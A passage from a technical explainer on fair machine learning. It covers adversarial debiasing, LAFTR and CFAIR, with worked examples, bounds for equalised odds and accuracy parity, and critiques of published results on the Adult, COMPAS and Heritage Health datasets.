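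At first, training got stuck in local minima, and the resulting models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. Zhang and colleagues found that it helped to strengthen the adversary's influence over time. They set α = √t at step t and made the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t, so that the product of the two shrank towards zero.

The adversary's formula may have contributed to the problem. Y enters only after being multiplied by s, so when s is near zero the adversary's output is the same for both labels. If s is exactly 0 or 1, the adversary can distinguish only three groups: people the predictor refuses, high earners it approves and low earners it approves. The adversary does no better than a constant guess only if each group makes up the same share of men as of women, and equal shares of refusals mean demographic parity. Adding Y as a separate input would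 let the adversary treat the two labels differently among people the predictor refuses, as the entropy argument requires.

Even so, the model they report came close to equalised odds. The test set contained 16,281 people.

| | Women, no adversary | Women, with adversary | Men, no adversary | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners, predicted low | 4,711 | 4,518 | 6,907 | 7,071 |
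| Low earners, predicted high | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| High earners, predicted low | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| High earners, predicted high | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| False positive rate | 0.0248 | 0.0647 | 0.0917 | 0.0701 |
| False negative rate | 0.4492 | 0.4458 | 0.3667 | 0.4349 |

Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The gap in false positive rates shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in false negative rates from 8.3 points to 1.1.

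The model reached these figures without moving to demographic parity. It predicted high income for 21.9% of men and 11.8% of women, a gap of 10 points, down from 17. By the identity for the selection gap, unequal error rates contributed about 7 of the original 17 points but less than 1 of the final 10. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the difference in base rates, which equalised odds allows.

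However, the model equalised the rates mostly by making more mistakes. It recognised only two more high-earning women than before, but wrongly predicted high income for 193 more women and missed 222 more high-earning men. The only rate that improved much was the false positive rate for men. Women made up a third of the test set but accounted for 191 of the 249 additional errors. The same tables also show a wider gap in predictive parity.

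Zhang and colleagues found neither remaining gap statistically significant, with p-values of 0.25 for low earners and 0.62 for high earners. This is limited evidence of equality because the test set had only 590 high-earning women, so a gap in false negative rates would have needed to exceed about 4 points to reach significance. The tables also come from one training run with the adversary and one without, so they don't show how much the results vary between runs.

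The comparison with Beutel and colleagues' earlier network is also hard to interpret because the two methods did not start from comparable classifiers. Without an adversary, the earlier network had a false negative rate of 6.5% for women, compared with 44.9% for Zhang and colleagues' predictor. Zhang and colleagues list gaps of 14.7 points in false positive rates and 7.0 in false negative rates for the earlier network after adversarial training, much larger than their own.

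Later users have found the method difficult to train. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports that a rerun of adversarial debiasing on Adult had 81.6% accuracy and an error-rate gap of 14.2 ± 8.6 points. The gap is evidence against the label-aware method only if the adversary received the label, but the spread shows how unreliable a single run can be.

The open-source fairness toolkit AIF360 includes a version of the method, which *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of method descriptions, classifies as suitable for binary classification on tabular data. When Celis and Keswani ran this version on their altered copies of Adult, it predicted low income for everyone on the three copies where label and sex were most strongly correlated. Predicting the same outcome for everyone satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds but is useless.

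The *Adversarial Mitigation* documentation for Fairlearn, another toolkit, warns of the same failure, known as mode collapse, and recommends Zhang and colleagues' schedule. In its example on Adult, which aims at demographic parity, the model with default settings predicted low income for 98% of women and 48% of men, a gap of 49 points and more than twice the gap in the true labels. After tuning, the gap was 13 points and accuracy was 80%.

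### Predicting recidivism

Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018), in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, applied a simplified version to the COMPAS data from Broward County. They kept only Black (59%) and white (41%) defendants, and used 8,230 records for training and 2,213 for testing. The predictor had two hidden layers of 256 units each, and the adversary had one layer of 100. The adversary received the predictor's logit, its output before conversion to a probability. They left out the projection and trained the predictor to minimise L_P − αL_A, with α = 1.

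They trained one adversary on the logit alone and another on the logit and the true outcome, but they present results only for the first. In the table, a gap is the absolute difference between Black and white defendants. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender.

| | COMPAS scores | Network without adversary | Network with adversary |
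|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in share labelled high-risk | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The adversary nearly closed all three gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, although the resulting scores were slightly worse calibrated across races than those of COMPAS. The adversary did not receive the label, so this good result is not evidence for conditioning on Y. It is another case in which adversarial training towards demographic parity also narrowed error gaps.

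The identity for the selection gap explains how all three gaps can be so small at once. If a moderately accurate classifier has a true positive rate 40 points above its false positive rate, a 10-point difference in base rates adds only 4 points to the gap in the share labelled high-risk.

The test set is also small once divided by race and outcome. If about half of each group reoffended, the standard error of each error-rate gap would be roughly 3 points, so a measured gap of 1 or 2 points would be consistent with a true gap of zero or of several points.

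Wadsworth and colleagues compare their 70% accuracy with the 65% to 66% of earlier methods that also reduced the error gaps on COMPAS data. But their network reached 70% even without an adversary, while the unmodified classifier from one of those earlier studies reached 67%. At least part of the advantage therefore comes from the predictor or the data rather than the adversary.

### What the hidden layers can still reveal

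Adversarial debiasing constrains only the predictor's output. Madras and colleagues point out that training against an optimal adversary of this kind, with a suitable loss, is equivalent to adding the fairness gap to the predictor's objective as a penalty. With cross-entropy, the penalty is the conditional mutual information I(A; Ŷ | Y). Neither penalty applies to information in the hidden layers that does not affect the output.

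Suppose the predictor's last hidden layer has two units. One holds an estimate of repayment that satisfies equalised odds, and the other holds A. If the output layer gives the second unit a weight of zero, the output doesn't help the adversary predict A, and training has succeeded. But a vendor who received the hidden layer could train a new classifier on it and approve applicants by group. Real networks have many more units, which leaves more room for information about A.

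If the adversary does not see the hidden layer, that layer may remain unfair. This does not matter to a lender who uses the trained predictor directly, but it does matter to a data owner who passes on the hidden layer as an encoding. When Madras and colleagues trained classifiers for new tasks on such a layer, the classifiers were on average about as unfair as those built on a network with no fairness training. Wadsworth and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of giving the adversary the hidden layer itself, and found training less stable and more dependent on tuning.

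## How can every classifier built on a representation be held to equalised odds?

A data owner who wants equalised odds from every vendor can train the encoder against an adversary that receives both the encoding Z and the true label Y. If even the best adversary cannot tell the groups apart among people with the same label, no classifier built on Z can have unequal error rates across groups. Madras and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations). Its main novelty is the adversary's loss, whose value for the best possible adversary limits the unfairness of every classifier that a vendor could build on Z.

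LAFTR has the same four networks as Edwards and Storkey's method: an encoder f, a classifier g, an adversary h and an optional decoder. The encoder may receive A along with the rest of the record. The classifier represents an indifferent vendor, who wants only accuracy, and the adversary represents a vendor who discriminates on purpose. The decoder reconstructs X from both Z and A, so Z does not need to contain A.

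The full objective is

L = αL_C + βL_Dec + γS

L_C is the classifier's loss, L_Dec is the reconstruction error, and S is the adversary's score, which rises as it predicts A better. The encoder, classifier and decoder take gradient steps to lower L, alternating with steps in which the adversary raises it. The weight α sets the importance of predicting Y, β that of keeping general information, and γ that of fairness. (Edwards and Storkey use the same letters in a different order.)

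### One score for each criterion

The adversary outputs a number h between 0 and 1, and its error on a person in group a is the absolute difference |h − a|. LAFTR averages these errors separately within each group, or within each combination of group and label, and then adds the averages. A small group therefore counts as much as a large one. Write e₀ and e₁ for the average errors in the two groups, and e₀₁, for example, for the average error among people with A = 0 and Y = 1. The scores are

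demographic parity: S = 1 − (e₀ + e₁)

equalised odds: S = 2 − (e₀₀ + e₁₀ + e₀₁ + e₁₁)

equal opportunity: S = 1 − (e₀y + e₁y), for one chosen label y

The constants 1 and 2 give an adversary a score of zero if it outputs the same value for everyone. If it always outputs 0.3, for instance, its error is 0.3 in one group and 0.7 in the other, and these errors add up to 1 for each label.

Suppose the lender's encoder gives each applicant one of three codes. The numbers are again invented.

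| | Low | Middle | High | Adversary's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, A = 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 0.40 |
| Would repay, A = 1 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Would default, A = 0 | 35 | 10 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Would default, A = 1 | 56 | 8 | 16 | 0.80 |

Among people who would repay, this adversary predicts group 0 for a High code and group 1 for any other code. Among people who would default, it predicts the reverse. It needs Y as an input because a High code suggests a different group in each case. Its errors add up to 1.60, so its equalised-odds score is 0.40, and no other adversary can score higher.

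The equal-opportunity score is 0.30 if the designer compares people who would repay, and 0.10 if the designer compares those who would default. For demographic parity, the best adversary guesses group 1 for a Low code and group 0 otherwise, without using the label, and scores 0.18.

### Why the best score limits every classifier

Madras and colleagues measure a classifier's equalised-odds gap as the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates. Write g₀₁ for the share of people with A = 0 and Y = 1 whom the classifier approves, and similarly for the other combinations. The gap is

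Δ(g) = |g₀₀ − g₁₀| + |g₀₁ − g₁₁|

The second term compares true positive rates, which differ between the groups by exactly as much as false negative rates do. Because Δ is a sum, a value of 0.10 could mean a gap of five percentage points in each rate.

The proof starts by simplifying the score. The error |h − a| equals h for people in group 0 and 1 − h for people in group 1. If h₀₁ and so on now stand for the adversary's average outputs, the equalised-odds score is

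S(h) = (1 − h₀₀) + h₁₀ + (1 − h₀₁) + h₁₁ − 2 = (h₁₀ − h₀₀) + (h₁₁ − h₀₁)

(The last line of the published proof has h instead of 1 − h in the third term. Creager (2023), a co-author, repeats the slip in his thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*. It does not affect the result.)

Now take any yes-or-no classifier g and construct an adversary from it, one label at a time. If g approves group 1 at least as often as group 0 among people with that label, let the adversary copy g's decision. Then h₁y − h₀y = g₁y − g₀y, which is not negative. If g approves group 0 more often, let the adversary output the opposite of g's decision. Then

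h₁y − h₀y = (1 − g₁y) − (1 − g₀y) = g₀y − g₁y

which is positive. Either way the difference equals |g₀y − g₁y|. Adding the two labels together gives S(h) = Δ(g).

The best adversary, h*, scores at least as high as this one. Therefore

Δ(g) ≤ S(h*), for every classifier g on Z

The adversary in the table comes from applying this construction to a classifier that approves only High codes. The classifier's true positive rates are 60% and 30%, and its false positive rates are 10% and 20%, so its gap is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, the same as the best score. In other cases the limit can be loose, because an adversary may use unrelated rules for the two labels, while a classifier has to apply one rule to everybody because its input doesn't include who will repay.

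The adversary's best score is the total variation distance between the groups' encodings among people with Y = 0, plus the same distance among people with Y = 1, so it is zero only if Z is independent of A given Y. The proof for demographic parity is the same without the labels, and the proof for equal opportunity uses only one label. During training, the networks output probabilities instead of decisions. Madras and colleagues treat each probability as the chance that a randomised decision is yes, and the bound then holds on average.

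### Reading the encoding or only the prediction

An adversary that receives only Y and one classifier's decision, as in the proof or in adversarial debiasing, can fail to detect equalised-odds gaps in other classifiers built on the same encoding.

Suppose a vendor in the example approves Middle and High codes. The true positive rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 30% in both groups, so an adversary given only decisions and labels scores zero. But a vendor who approves only High codes has a gap of 0.40. An adversary can detect this risk only if it receives the codes as input.

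The encoder could remove the risk by merging Middle and High into one code. The equalised-odds score would fall from 0.40 to zero, but the demographic-parity score would stay at 0.18, because the remaining difference comes from the base rates. The first vendor's decisions wouldn't change, but the cautious vendor would lose the distinction its policy depended on, even if that distinction helped to predict repayment. Training against the encoding can therefore remove information that a single fair classifier could still use. A lender that never shares its encoding has little reason to accept this loss, but a data owner who sells to unknown vendors has a reason to.

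### What the guarantee needs

The theorem concerns the score of the best adversary, but during training we see only the score of the current adversary, which may be much lower. In the example, the encoder could swap the codes Middle and High for everyone. The current adversary's score would drop from 0.40 to −0.40, but the encoding would contain the same information, so a retrained adversary would score 0.40 again. The encoder can therefore lower one adversary's score without becoming any fairer.

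*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) identifies two reasons why the trained adversary falls short. The optimisation problem is not convex, so training can stall before it reaches a solution. The adversary also has a fixed architecture, so a different kind of network may detect what it misses.

To isolate the optimisation problem, they used artificial data with a known perfect solution. Each group consisted of two clusters of points in the plane, and reversing the sign of every point in one group made the groups indistinguishable while leaving the label easy to predict. Adversarial training from 100 random starting points rarely found an encoding that hid the group completely.

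To examine the architecture problem, Balunović and colleagues trained LAFTR on the Adult dataset with an adversary of one hidden layer and eight units. An adversary of this size recovered sex from the finished encoding with 72.05% accuracy, while a network with three layers of 200 units reached 84.58%. These figures are for the demographic-parity version of LAFTR, not the equalised-odds version, but both versions rely on the trained adversary in the same way.

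A cross-entropy adversary has the same weakness. Song, Kalluri and colleagues prove in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) that it gives an upper limit on the information about A in Z only after adding a term for the adversary's distance from the optimum. A data owner can't determine that distance from the training loss, so they should at least train several new and larger adversaries on the frozen encoding before releasing it.

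The guarantee also requires the encodings of people with a given group and label to have the same distribution in the vendor's population as in the owner's. The proportions of groups and labels may differ, because the score averages each combination of group and label separately. If the second group's base rate rose from 20% to 40% but its good risks and its defaulters each kept the same mix of encodings, the limit would still be 0.40. A recession that changed which kinds of people default could invalidate the guarantee.

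Finally, the vendor must use Z alone. The theorem does not apply if the vendor also knows A or has other data that reveal it. The owner may need A for every person, because the encoder in the experiments takes A as an input.

### Absolute error or cross-entropy?

Edwards and Storkey's adversary uses cross-entropy averaged over everyone. Madras and colleagues argue that on unbalanced data this can give the adversary the wrong objective. Their example has one binary code and a second group that makes up 5% of the population.

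| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Z = 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

A vendor who approved only people with Z = 1 would select 3% of the first group and 40% of the second, a gap of 37 points. The adversary with the lowest cross-entropy assigns the second group (A = 1) a probability of about 0.03 when Z = 0 and 0.40 when Z = 1. Neither probability exceeds one half, so if the adversary has to choose a group, it predicts the first for everyone and detects no gap. The adversary that maximises LAFTR's score predicts the second group whenever Z = 1 and scores 0.37, the full gap.

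In this example, cross-entropy still pushes the encoder to hide the group, though weakly. The encoder is trained against the adversary's probabilities rather than its guesses, and these probabilities depend on Z. The best adversary's loss is 0.167, compared with 0.199 if it ignores Z.

Most of the problem comes from the averaging. If the cross-entropy loss gave the two groups equal total weight, the best adversary would assign a probability of 0.93 to the second group when Z = 1 and 0.38 when Z = 0. It would then make the same guesses as LAFTR's adversary.

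Absolute error has a theoretical advantage even after reweighting, because its best score is exactly the largest selection gap that any classifier on Z can have. A reweighted cross-entropy loss gives only a looser limit on that gap. Let I be the amount by which the best adversary's loss falls below log 2, the loss from a 50/50 guess. Pinsker's inequality implies that the gap is at most √(2I). In the example, I is 0.115, so the limit is 48 points, compared with a true maximum of 37.

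Cross-entropy is easier to optimise than absolute error. A network usually computes the probability of a group by mapping an unbounded number u to the range from 0 to 1. If the adversary assigns a probability of only 0.01 to a person's true group, the slope of the absolute error with respect to u is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, while the slope of the cross-entropy is 0.99. The gradient for correcting this confident mistake is therefore 100 times as large with cross-entropy.

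Madras and colleagues concede that absolute error can be hard to optimise with gradients and that other losses may be suitable. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (2020) used squared error instead when running LAFTR, partly for easier convergence. Zhao and colleagues found that cross-entropy reduced the equalised-odds gap on Adult more than absolute error did, but their method also trains two adversaries where LAFTR trains one, as *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) notes.

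Giving every combination of group and label equal weight also has a practical drawback. High-earning women make up less than 4% of the Adult dataset, so the batches of 64 people that Madras and colleagues train on contain about two of them on average. If the averages are taken within the batch, these two women determine a quarter of the adversary's equalised-odds loss, which is likely to make its gradients noisy.

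### Trade-offs on Adult

Madras and colleagues tested LAFTR in two stages that imitate an owner and a vendor. They first trained an encoder on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and froze it. They then trained a new classifier, without any fairness constraint, on the encodings of people who were not in the encoder's training data, and measured its accuracy and gaps.

The networks were small, with one hidden layer of eight units and an encoding of eight numbers. The classifier's weight α was 1 and there was no decoder. The fairness weight γ ranged from 0.1 to 4 for each of the three adversary scores.

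At small gaps, the score designed for a fairness criterion tended to give the best accuracy for that criterion. For example, training with the equalised-odds score gave the best accuracy at small equalised-odds gaps. For demographic parity, LAFTR also did better at small gaps than an adversary with Edwards and Storkey's cross-entropy loss. At larger gaps the ranking was inconsistent, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

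In Madras and colleagues' slides, the accuracy axis of the equalised-odds plot runs only from 0.838 to 0.850, while the gap ranges from about 0.02 to 0.16. An owner could apparently remove most of the gap while losing around one percentage point of accuracy. The narrow accuracy range also makes the methods hard to rank, because an accuracy of 85% on a test set of about 16,000 people has a standard error of roughly 0.3 percentage points.

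Each result is the median of seven runs, but Madras and colleagues trained all seven classifiers on one frozen encoder, so the median smooths out variation between classifiers but not between encoders. Variation between encoders is probably larger, because adversarial training is unstable. The plotted curves also include only the settings that no other setting beat on both accuracy and fairness, which favours methods with a few lucky runs.

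Madras and colleagues give cross-entropy as the classifier's loss in the preprint's main text but absolute error in the published text, which also makes the experiment harder to reproduce. In both versions, they report that other choices made training unstable.

### Ten new prediction tasks

An owner may not know what a vendor will predict. To test this case, Madras and colleagues trained the encoder on the Heritage Health data with the equalised-odds score, using age as the sensitive attribute and the Charlson index as Y. Each new task was to predict whether a patient had filed an insurance claim that year for a particular group of conditions. They chose the ten most common of the 46 groups in the data, with base rates from 9% to 60%.

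They set the reconstruction weight β to 1, because otherwise the adversary would remove information that was unrelated to the Charlson index but might matter for a new task. They set α to zero, which removed the classifier from training and worked better in practice. The adversary still used the Charlson label. After freezing the encoder, they divided about 20,000 held-out patients into training, validation and test sets for the new tasks.

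The table gives the equalised-odds gap on each task. The "Raw data" column shows results for a network trained directly on the patients' records. The other columns show results for classifiers built on a frozen encoding from LAFTR, from a network whose adversary received only the prediction and the label, from a network with a fairness penalty, or from a network with no fairness training.

| Task code | LAFTR | Output-only adversary | Fairness penalty | No fairness training | Raw data |
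|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSC2A3 | 0.281 | 0.378 | 0.381 | 0.370 | 0.362 |
| METAB3 | 0.439 | 0.478 | 0.436 | 0.579 | 0.510 |
| ARTHSPIN | 0.188 | 0.337 | 0.373 | 0.323 | 0.280 |
| NEUMENT | 0.199 | 0.450 | 0.332 | 0.419 | 0.419 |
| RESPR4 | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.223 | 0.160 | 0.181 |
| MISCHRT | 0.095 | 0.206 | 0.171 | 0.213 | 0.217 |
| SKNAUT | 0.155 | 0.315 | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.324 |
| GIBLEED | 0.110 | 0.187 | 0.141 | 0.176 | 0.189 |
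| INFEC4 | 0.044 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.106 |
| TRAUMA | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Average | 0.158 | 0.249 | 0.232 | 0.244 | 0.261 |

LAFTR had the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks and came close to the smallest on the other three. Its accuracy was only marginally lower than that of the other encodings. Madras and colleagues report that LAFTR reduced the gap by an average of about 20% relative to the raw data, but the ten relative reductions in their table average 41%, about twice as much. The chart in their slides has an axis that extends to −0.4, which also fits the larger figure better.

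LAFTR's average gap was also well below that of the output-only adversary, which supports giving the adversary the encoding. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, though, because LAFTR trained its encoder to reconstruct records, without a classifier, while an output-only adversary needs a classifier's output. Some of LAFTR's gaps also remained large, such as on METAB3, where the differences in false positive and false negative rates added up to 44 points.

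Madras and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict the age group from each encoding. It was right for 76.1% of patients when given LAFTR's encoding, and for 78.4% to 78.7% when given the others. Always guessing the larger group would be right for about 74%. LAFTR's encoding seems to reveal less about age, but accuracy is a poor measure of this.

Equalised odds allows Z to reveal age to the extent that the Charlson label does, so some probe accuracy above 74% could be legitimate. A better test would also give the probe the label. Accuracy, like cross-entropy, can also miss a leak when one group is much larger. In the example with one binary code, the most accurate guesser is right 95% of the time, the same as one that always guesses the larger group, yet a vendor could still produce a selection gap of 37 points.

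The theorem does not cover any of these ten tasks. It limits the gap among patients with the same Charlson label, whereas equalised odds on a new task compares patients with the same claim record. For instance, two age groups can have identical encodings among patients with the same Charlson label but different encodings among those who filed a respiratory claim. The improvement on the new tasks is therefore an empirical result from one dataset, and no informative encoding could guarantee it for every possible task.

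## Can equalised odds be combined with equal accuracy?

When base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both equalised odds and accuracy parity only if its false positive rate equals its false negative rate. For the lender's first classifier, these rates were 10% and 20% in both groups, so it satisfied equalised odds but erred on 15% of one group and 12% of the other. Zhao and colleagues designed CFAIR ("conditional fair representations") to satisfy both criteria. They said it was an open question whether anyone could guarantee both at once.

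### Two adversaries and a balanced error rate

CFAIR trains one adversary on people with Y = 0 and another on people with Y = 1. It also replaces ordinary error with the balanced error rate, for the classifier and for both adversaries. A classifier's balanced error rate is

BER(Ŷ, Y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) + P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1) = FPR + FNR

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. A perfect classifier has a BER of 0, and one that gives everybody the same answer has a BER of 1. For an adversary, the BER is the share of group 0 that it mistakes for group 1, plus the share of group 1 that it mistakes for group 0.

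Write h′ for the adversary that sees people with Y = 0, and h″ for the one that sees people with Y = 1. The training problem is to minimise the following over the encoder and the classifier g, while maximising it over the adversaries:

BER(g(Z), Y) − λ [BER₀(h′(Z), A) + BER₁(h″(Z), A)]

Each adversary's error rate covers only people with the label in its subscript. The adversaries raise the expression by making fewer errors, and the encoder lowers it by causing more.

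If the adversaries make yes-or-no guesses, the bracket contains the same four average errors that LAFTR subtracts from 2. For the lender's three codes, the best adversaries have a BER of 0.70 among people who would repay and 0.90 among those who would default. These add up to 1.60, and subtracting that from 2 gives the LAFTR score of 0.40 found earlier. So in their ideal forms the two methods penalise the encoder identically, and they differ only in how they approximate this penalty during training.

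Counting mistakes gives no usable gradient, and minimising the count directly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a class-weighted cross-entropy. If q is the probability that the classifier gives to a person's true label, its loss is the average over people of

−log(q) / P(Y = y), where y is the person's label

If a decision is drawn at random according to the classifier's probabilities, it is wrong with probability 1 − q, where q is the probability given to the correct label. Since 1 − q never exceeds −log(q), the weighted loss is an upper bound on the BER of such decisions. Each adversary's loss has the same form, with weights that make the two groups count equally among people with the same label.

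The weights change the classifier's decisions. In the Adult dataset, 24.6% of people have a high income, so missing a high earner adds about three times as much to the loss as wrongly predicting a high income. The classifier that minimises this loss predicts a high income for anyone whose chance of having one exceeds 24.6%, instead of the usual 50%. To measure the effect of this change, Zhao and colleagues also tested a variant, CFAIR-EO, which trains the classifier with ordinary cross-entropy and keeps the weights only for the adversaries.

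### What conditional alignment guarantees

CFAIR's adversaries push the encodings towards conditional alignment, where people with the same label have the same distribution of encodings in both groups. Any classifier on such encodings satisfies equalised odds, as shown earlier. Zhao and colleagues also proved several results about errors and selection rates.

Conditional alignment weakens Zhao and Gordon's lower limit on the groups' summed error, which is the base-rate gap minus the distance between the groups' encodings. Under alignment, each group is a mixture of the same two distributions, one for people who would repay and one for people who would default, and only the proportions differ. If δ is the total variation distance between these two distributions, the distance between the groups is |p₀ − p₁| δ, and the limit becomes

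Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| (1 − δ)

Under conditional alignment, the limit is zero only when δ = 1, as it is for an encoder that separates the two labels completely. Zhao and colleagues write that the limit is zero under conditional alignment, without this condition on δ.

Selection rates follow from the identity for the selection gap. When both groups have the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f, only the base-rate term remains:

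selection gap = |p₀ − p₁| × |t − f|

Since |t − f| is at most 1, the selection gap cannot exceed the base-rate gap. For the lender's first classifier, the selection gap is 0.30 × 0.70, or 21 points. Zhao and colleagues describe this as preserving the demographic parity gap "for free", but they are comparing it with a perfect classifier, not with whatever the lender used before. A lender who switched to this classifier from approving the top 35 in each group would widen the selection gap from zero to 21 points.

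The gap closes only if t = f, which means that decisions are independent of repayment. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* gives the example of a bank that, in each of two age groups, shortlists 30% of the mortgage applicants who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't.

Error also has upper limits under equalised odds. Zhao and colleagues show that the two groups' error rates add up to at most twice the BER, and that the worse-off group's error rate is at most BER × (1 + |p₀ − p₁|/2), which is 34.5% for the lender. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit of 20%, because each group's error rate is a weighted average of the FNR and the FPR and so cannot exceed the larger of the two.

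### When the error gap closes

The main theorem covers any classifier, including one that violates equalised odds:

error gap ≤ |p₀ − p₁| × BER + 2 × equalised-odds gap

The error gap is |Err₀ − Err₁|. The BER covers both groups together, and the equalised-odds gap is the larger of the differences in false positive and true positive rates. (Madras and colleagues add the two differences instead.)

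To see why this holds, write a group's error rate as

Errₐ = pₐ FNRₐ + (1 − pₐ) FPRₐ

If we replace each group's FNR and FPR with the rates for the whole population, the difference between the groups' error rates becomes (p₀ − p₁)(FNR − FPR), whose absolute value is at most |p₀ − p₁|(FNR + FPR). The replacement changes the difference by at most one equalised-odds gap for each label, which gives the second term.

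If equalised odds holds exactly, the groups already share both rates and no replacement is necessary. The result is then an identity:

error gap = |p₀ − p₁| × |FPR − FNR|

For the lender this gives 0.30 × 0.10, or the 3 points between 15% and 12%.

Zhang and colleagues' debiased classifier for Adult nearly satisfies equalised odds, so we can use it to test the identity on real data. The base rates in their test set are 30.0% for men and 10.9% for women, a gap of 0.191. Across both sexes, the FPR is 0.068 and the FNR is 0.437, a difference of 0.369. From these two differences, the identity gives an expected error gap of about 0.070. The measured gap is 0.073 (17.9% for men and 10.6% for women). The theorem's upper limit is much looser, at 0.118. The gap was 0.103 before debiasing, and it narrowed mainly because the error rate for women rose from 7.1% to 10.6%.

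The identity also suggests a simple way to reach accuracy parity. If a score is independent of A given Y, equalised odds holds at every threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the FPR and reduces the FNR, so the two are equal at some threshold. If many people share a score, the lender may have to randomise among them to make the rates equal. A designer with such a score can therefore satisfy both criteria by choosing that threshold, without a balanced loss.

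Minimising the BER does not necessarily make the FPR and FNR equal. Suppose one threshold gives an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20%, and another gives 14% for both. The first has the lower BER (25% against 28%), but if the groups' base rates are 30 points apart, it leaves an error gap of 4.5 points. Zhao and colleagues say that minimising the BER is enough for accuracy parity among classifiers that satisfy equalised odds, but their theorem supports this only if the BER can be brought close to zero. They do note that the gap can vanish at a higher BER if the FPR and FNR are equal.

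Equal accuracy can also leave both groups worse off. If the lender approved a random one in eleven of the applicants it now refuses, the FPR and FNR would both be 18.2% in each group. This would satisfy both criteria, but it would raise the groups' error rates from 15% and 12% to 18.2%.

It is not obvious that a lender using equalised odds should also want equal accuracy. Under equalised odds, applicants who would repay already face the same risk of refusal in either group, and applicants who would default have the same chance of approval. Any remaining gap in the overall error rate arises only because the groups contain different proportions of these two kinds of applicant. If wrongly refusing someone and wrongly approving someone have very different consequences, there is little reason to equalise the overall error rate.

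The case for equal accuracy is stronger where all mistakes are equally bad. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2024), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, study software that identifies which groups an online post is about. They argue that mistaking a post about Latinx people for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse, so they train for accuracy parity. They also present an impossibility result that accuracy parity and equalised odds cannot both hold under realistic conditions such as unequal base rates. By the identity, unequal base rates alone do not create a conflict, because the FPR may equal the FNR. But the two are rarely equal in a classifier trained for ordinary accuracy on unbalanced labels, so the conflict will be common in practice.

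### Results on Adult and COMPAS

Zhao and colleagues compared five networks with the same basic architecture: one without an adversary, one with Edwards and Storkey's label-blind adversary, LAFTR, CFAIR-EO and CFAIR. The encoding had 60 units for Adult and 10 for COMPAS. They assumed that the sensitive attribute is known only during training, which rules out group-specific thresholds. The adversary's weight λ ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 on Adult and from 0.1 to 10 on COMPAS.

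| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 30,162 | 4,320 |
| Test set | 15,060 | 1,852 |
| Base rates | 31.0% (men), 11.3% (women) | 40.0% (white), 52.9% (Black) |
| Share of everyone with Y = 1 | 24.6% | 46.7% |
| CFAIR's cost of a false negative relative to a false positive | 3.1 | 1.1 |

On the Adult dataset, CFAIR, CFAIR-EO and LAFTR all reached small equalised-odds gaps and also reduced the selection gap. The label-blind adversary reduced the selection gap most. Only CFAIR nearly closed the error gap, at λ = 1,000. The error gap stayed at around 0.12 for every other network, but CFAIR had a much higher summed error.

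Zhao and colleagues attribute the large error gaps to the unequal numbers of men and women. The identity suggests that the labels are the cause instead, because it does not include group sizes. If LAFTR and CFAIR-EO had satisfied equalised odds exactly, an error gap of 0.12 would require their FNR and FPR to differ by about 61 percentage points. If the FNR was the higher rate, they would have missed at least 61% of high earners. CFAIR's weights counteract this by penalising missed high earners more heavily, but they also produce many more false positives among the three quarters of people with low incomes, which raises the overall error.

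A classifier can have an error gap near zero and still be useless. A coin toss has an FPR and an FNR of 50% for every group, so it satisfies equalised odds and accuracy parity perfectly. When *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* tested CFAIR on Adult, CFAIR's results for accuracy and fairness fell outside the range of the charts. The paper links this to using a balanced error rate with skewed labels. The charts use ordinary accuracy, which CFAIR is not designed to maximise, and leave out the error gap, so they show CFAIR's loss of accuracy but not its main benefit.

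On COMPAS, CFAIR reduced the error gap, the equalised-odds gap and the selection gap, and lost the least accuracy of the fair methods. CFAIR-EO was slightly worse on fairness and error. The balanced loss could do little harm here because the labels are almost balanced and the two kinds of mistake have nearly the same weight.

For the same reason, though, the balanced loss should make little difference on COMPAS, and CFAIR's small lead over CFAIR-EO may be due to chance. If each group's error rate was about one third, the standard error of the gap between them would be roughly 2 percentage points on this test set.

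A later rerun in *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* shows a similar contrast between the datasets. Of the adversarial methods it tested, CFAIR came closest to equalised odds on COMPAS, but the label-blind adversary came closest on Adult. The Adult result conflicts with the original experiment, but the rerun trained random forests on the encodings, which may account for some of the difference.

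### Why did CFAIR-EO do better than LAFTR?

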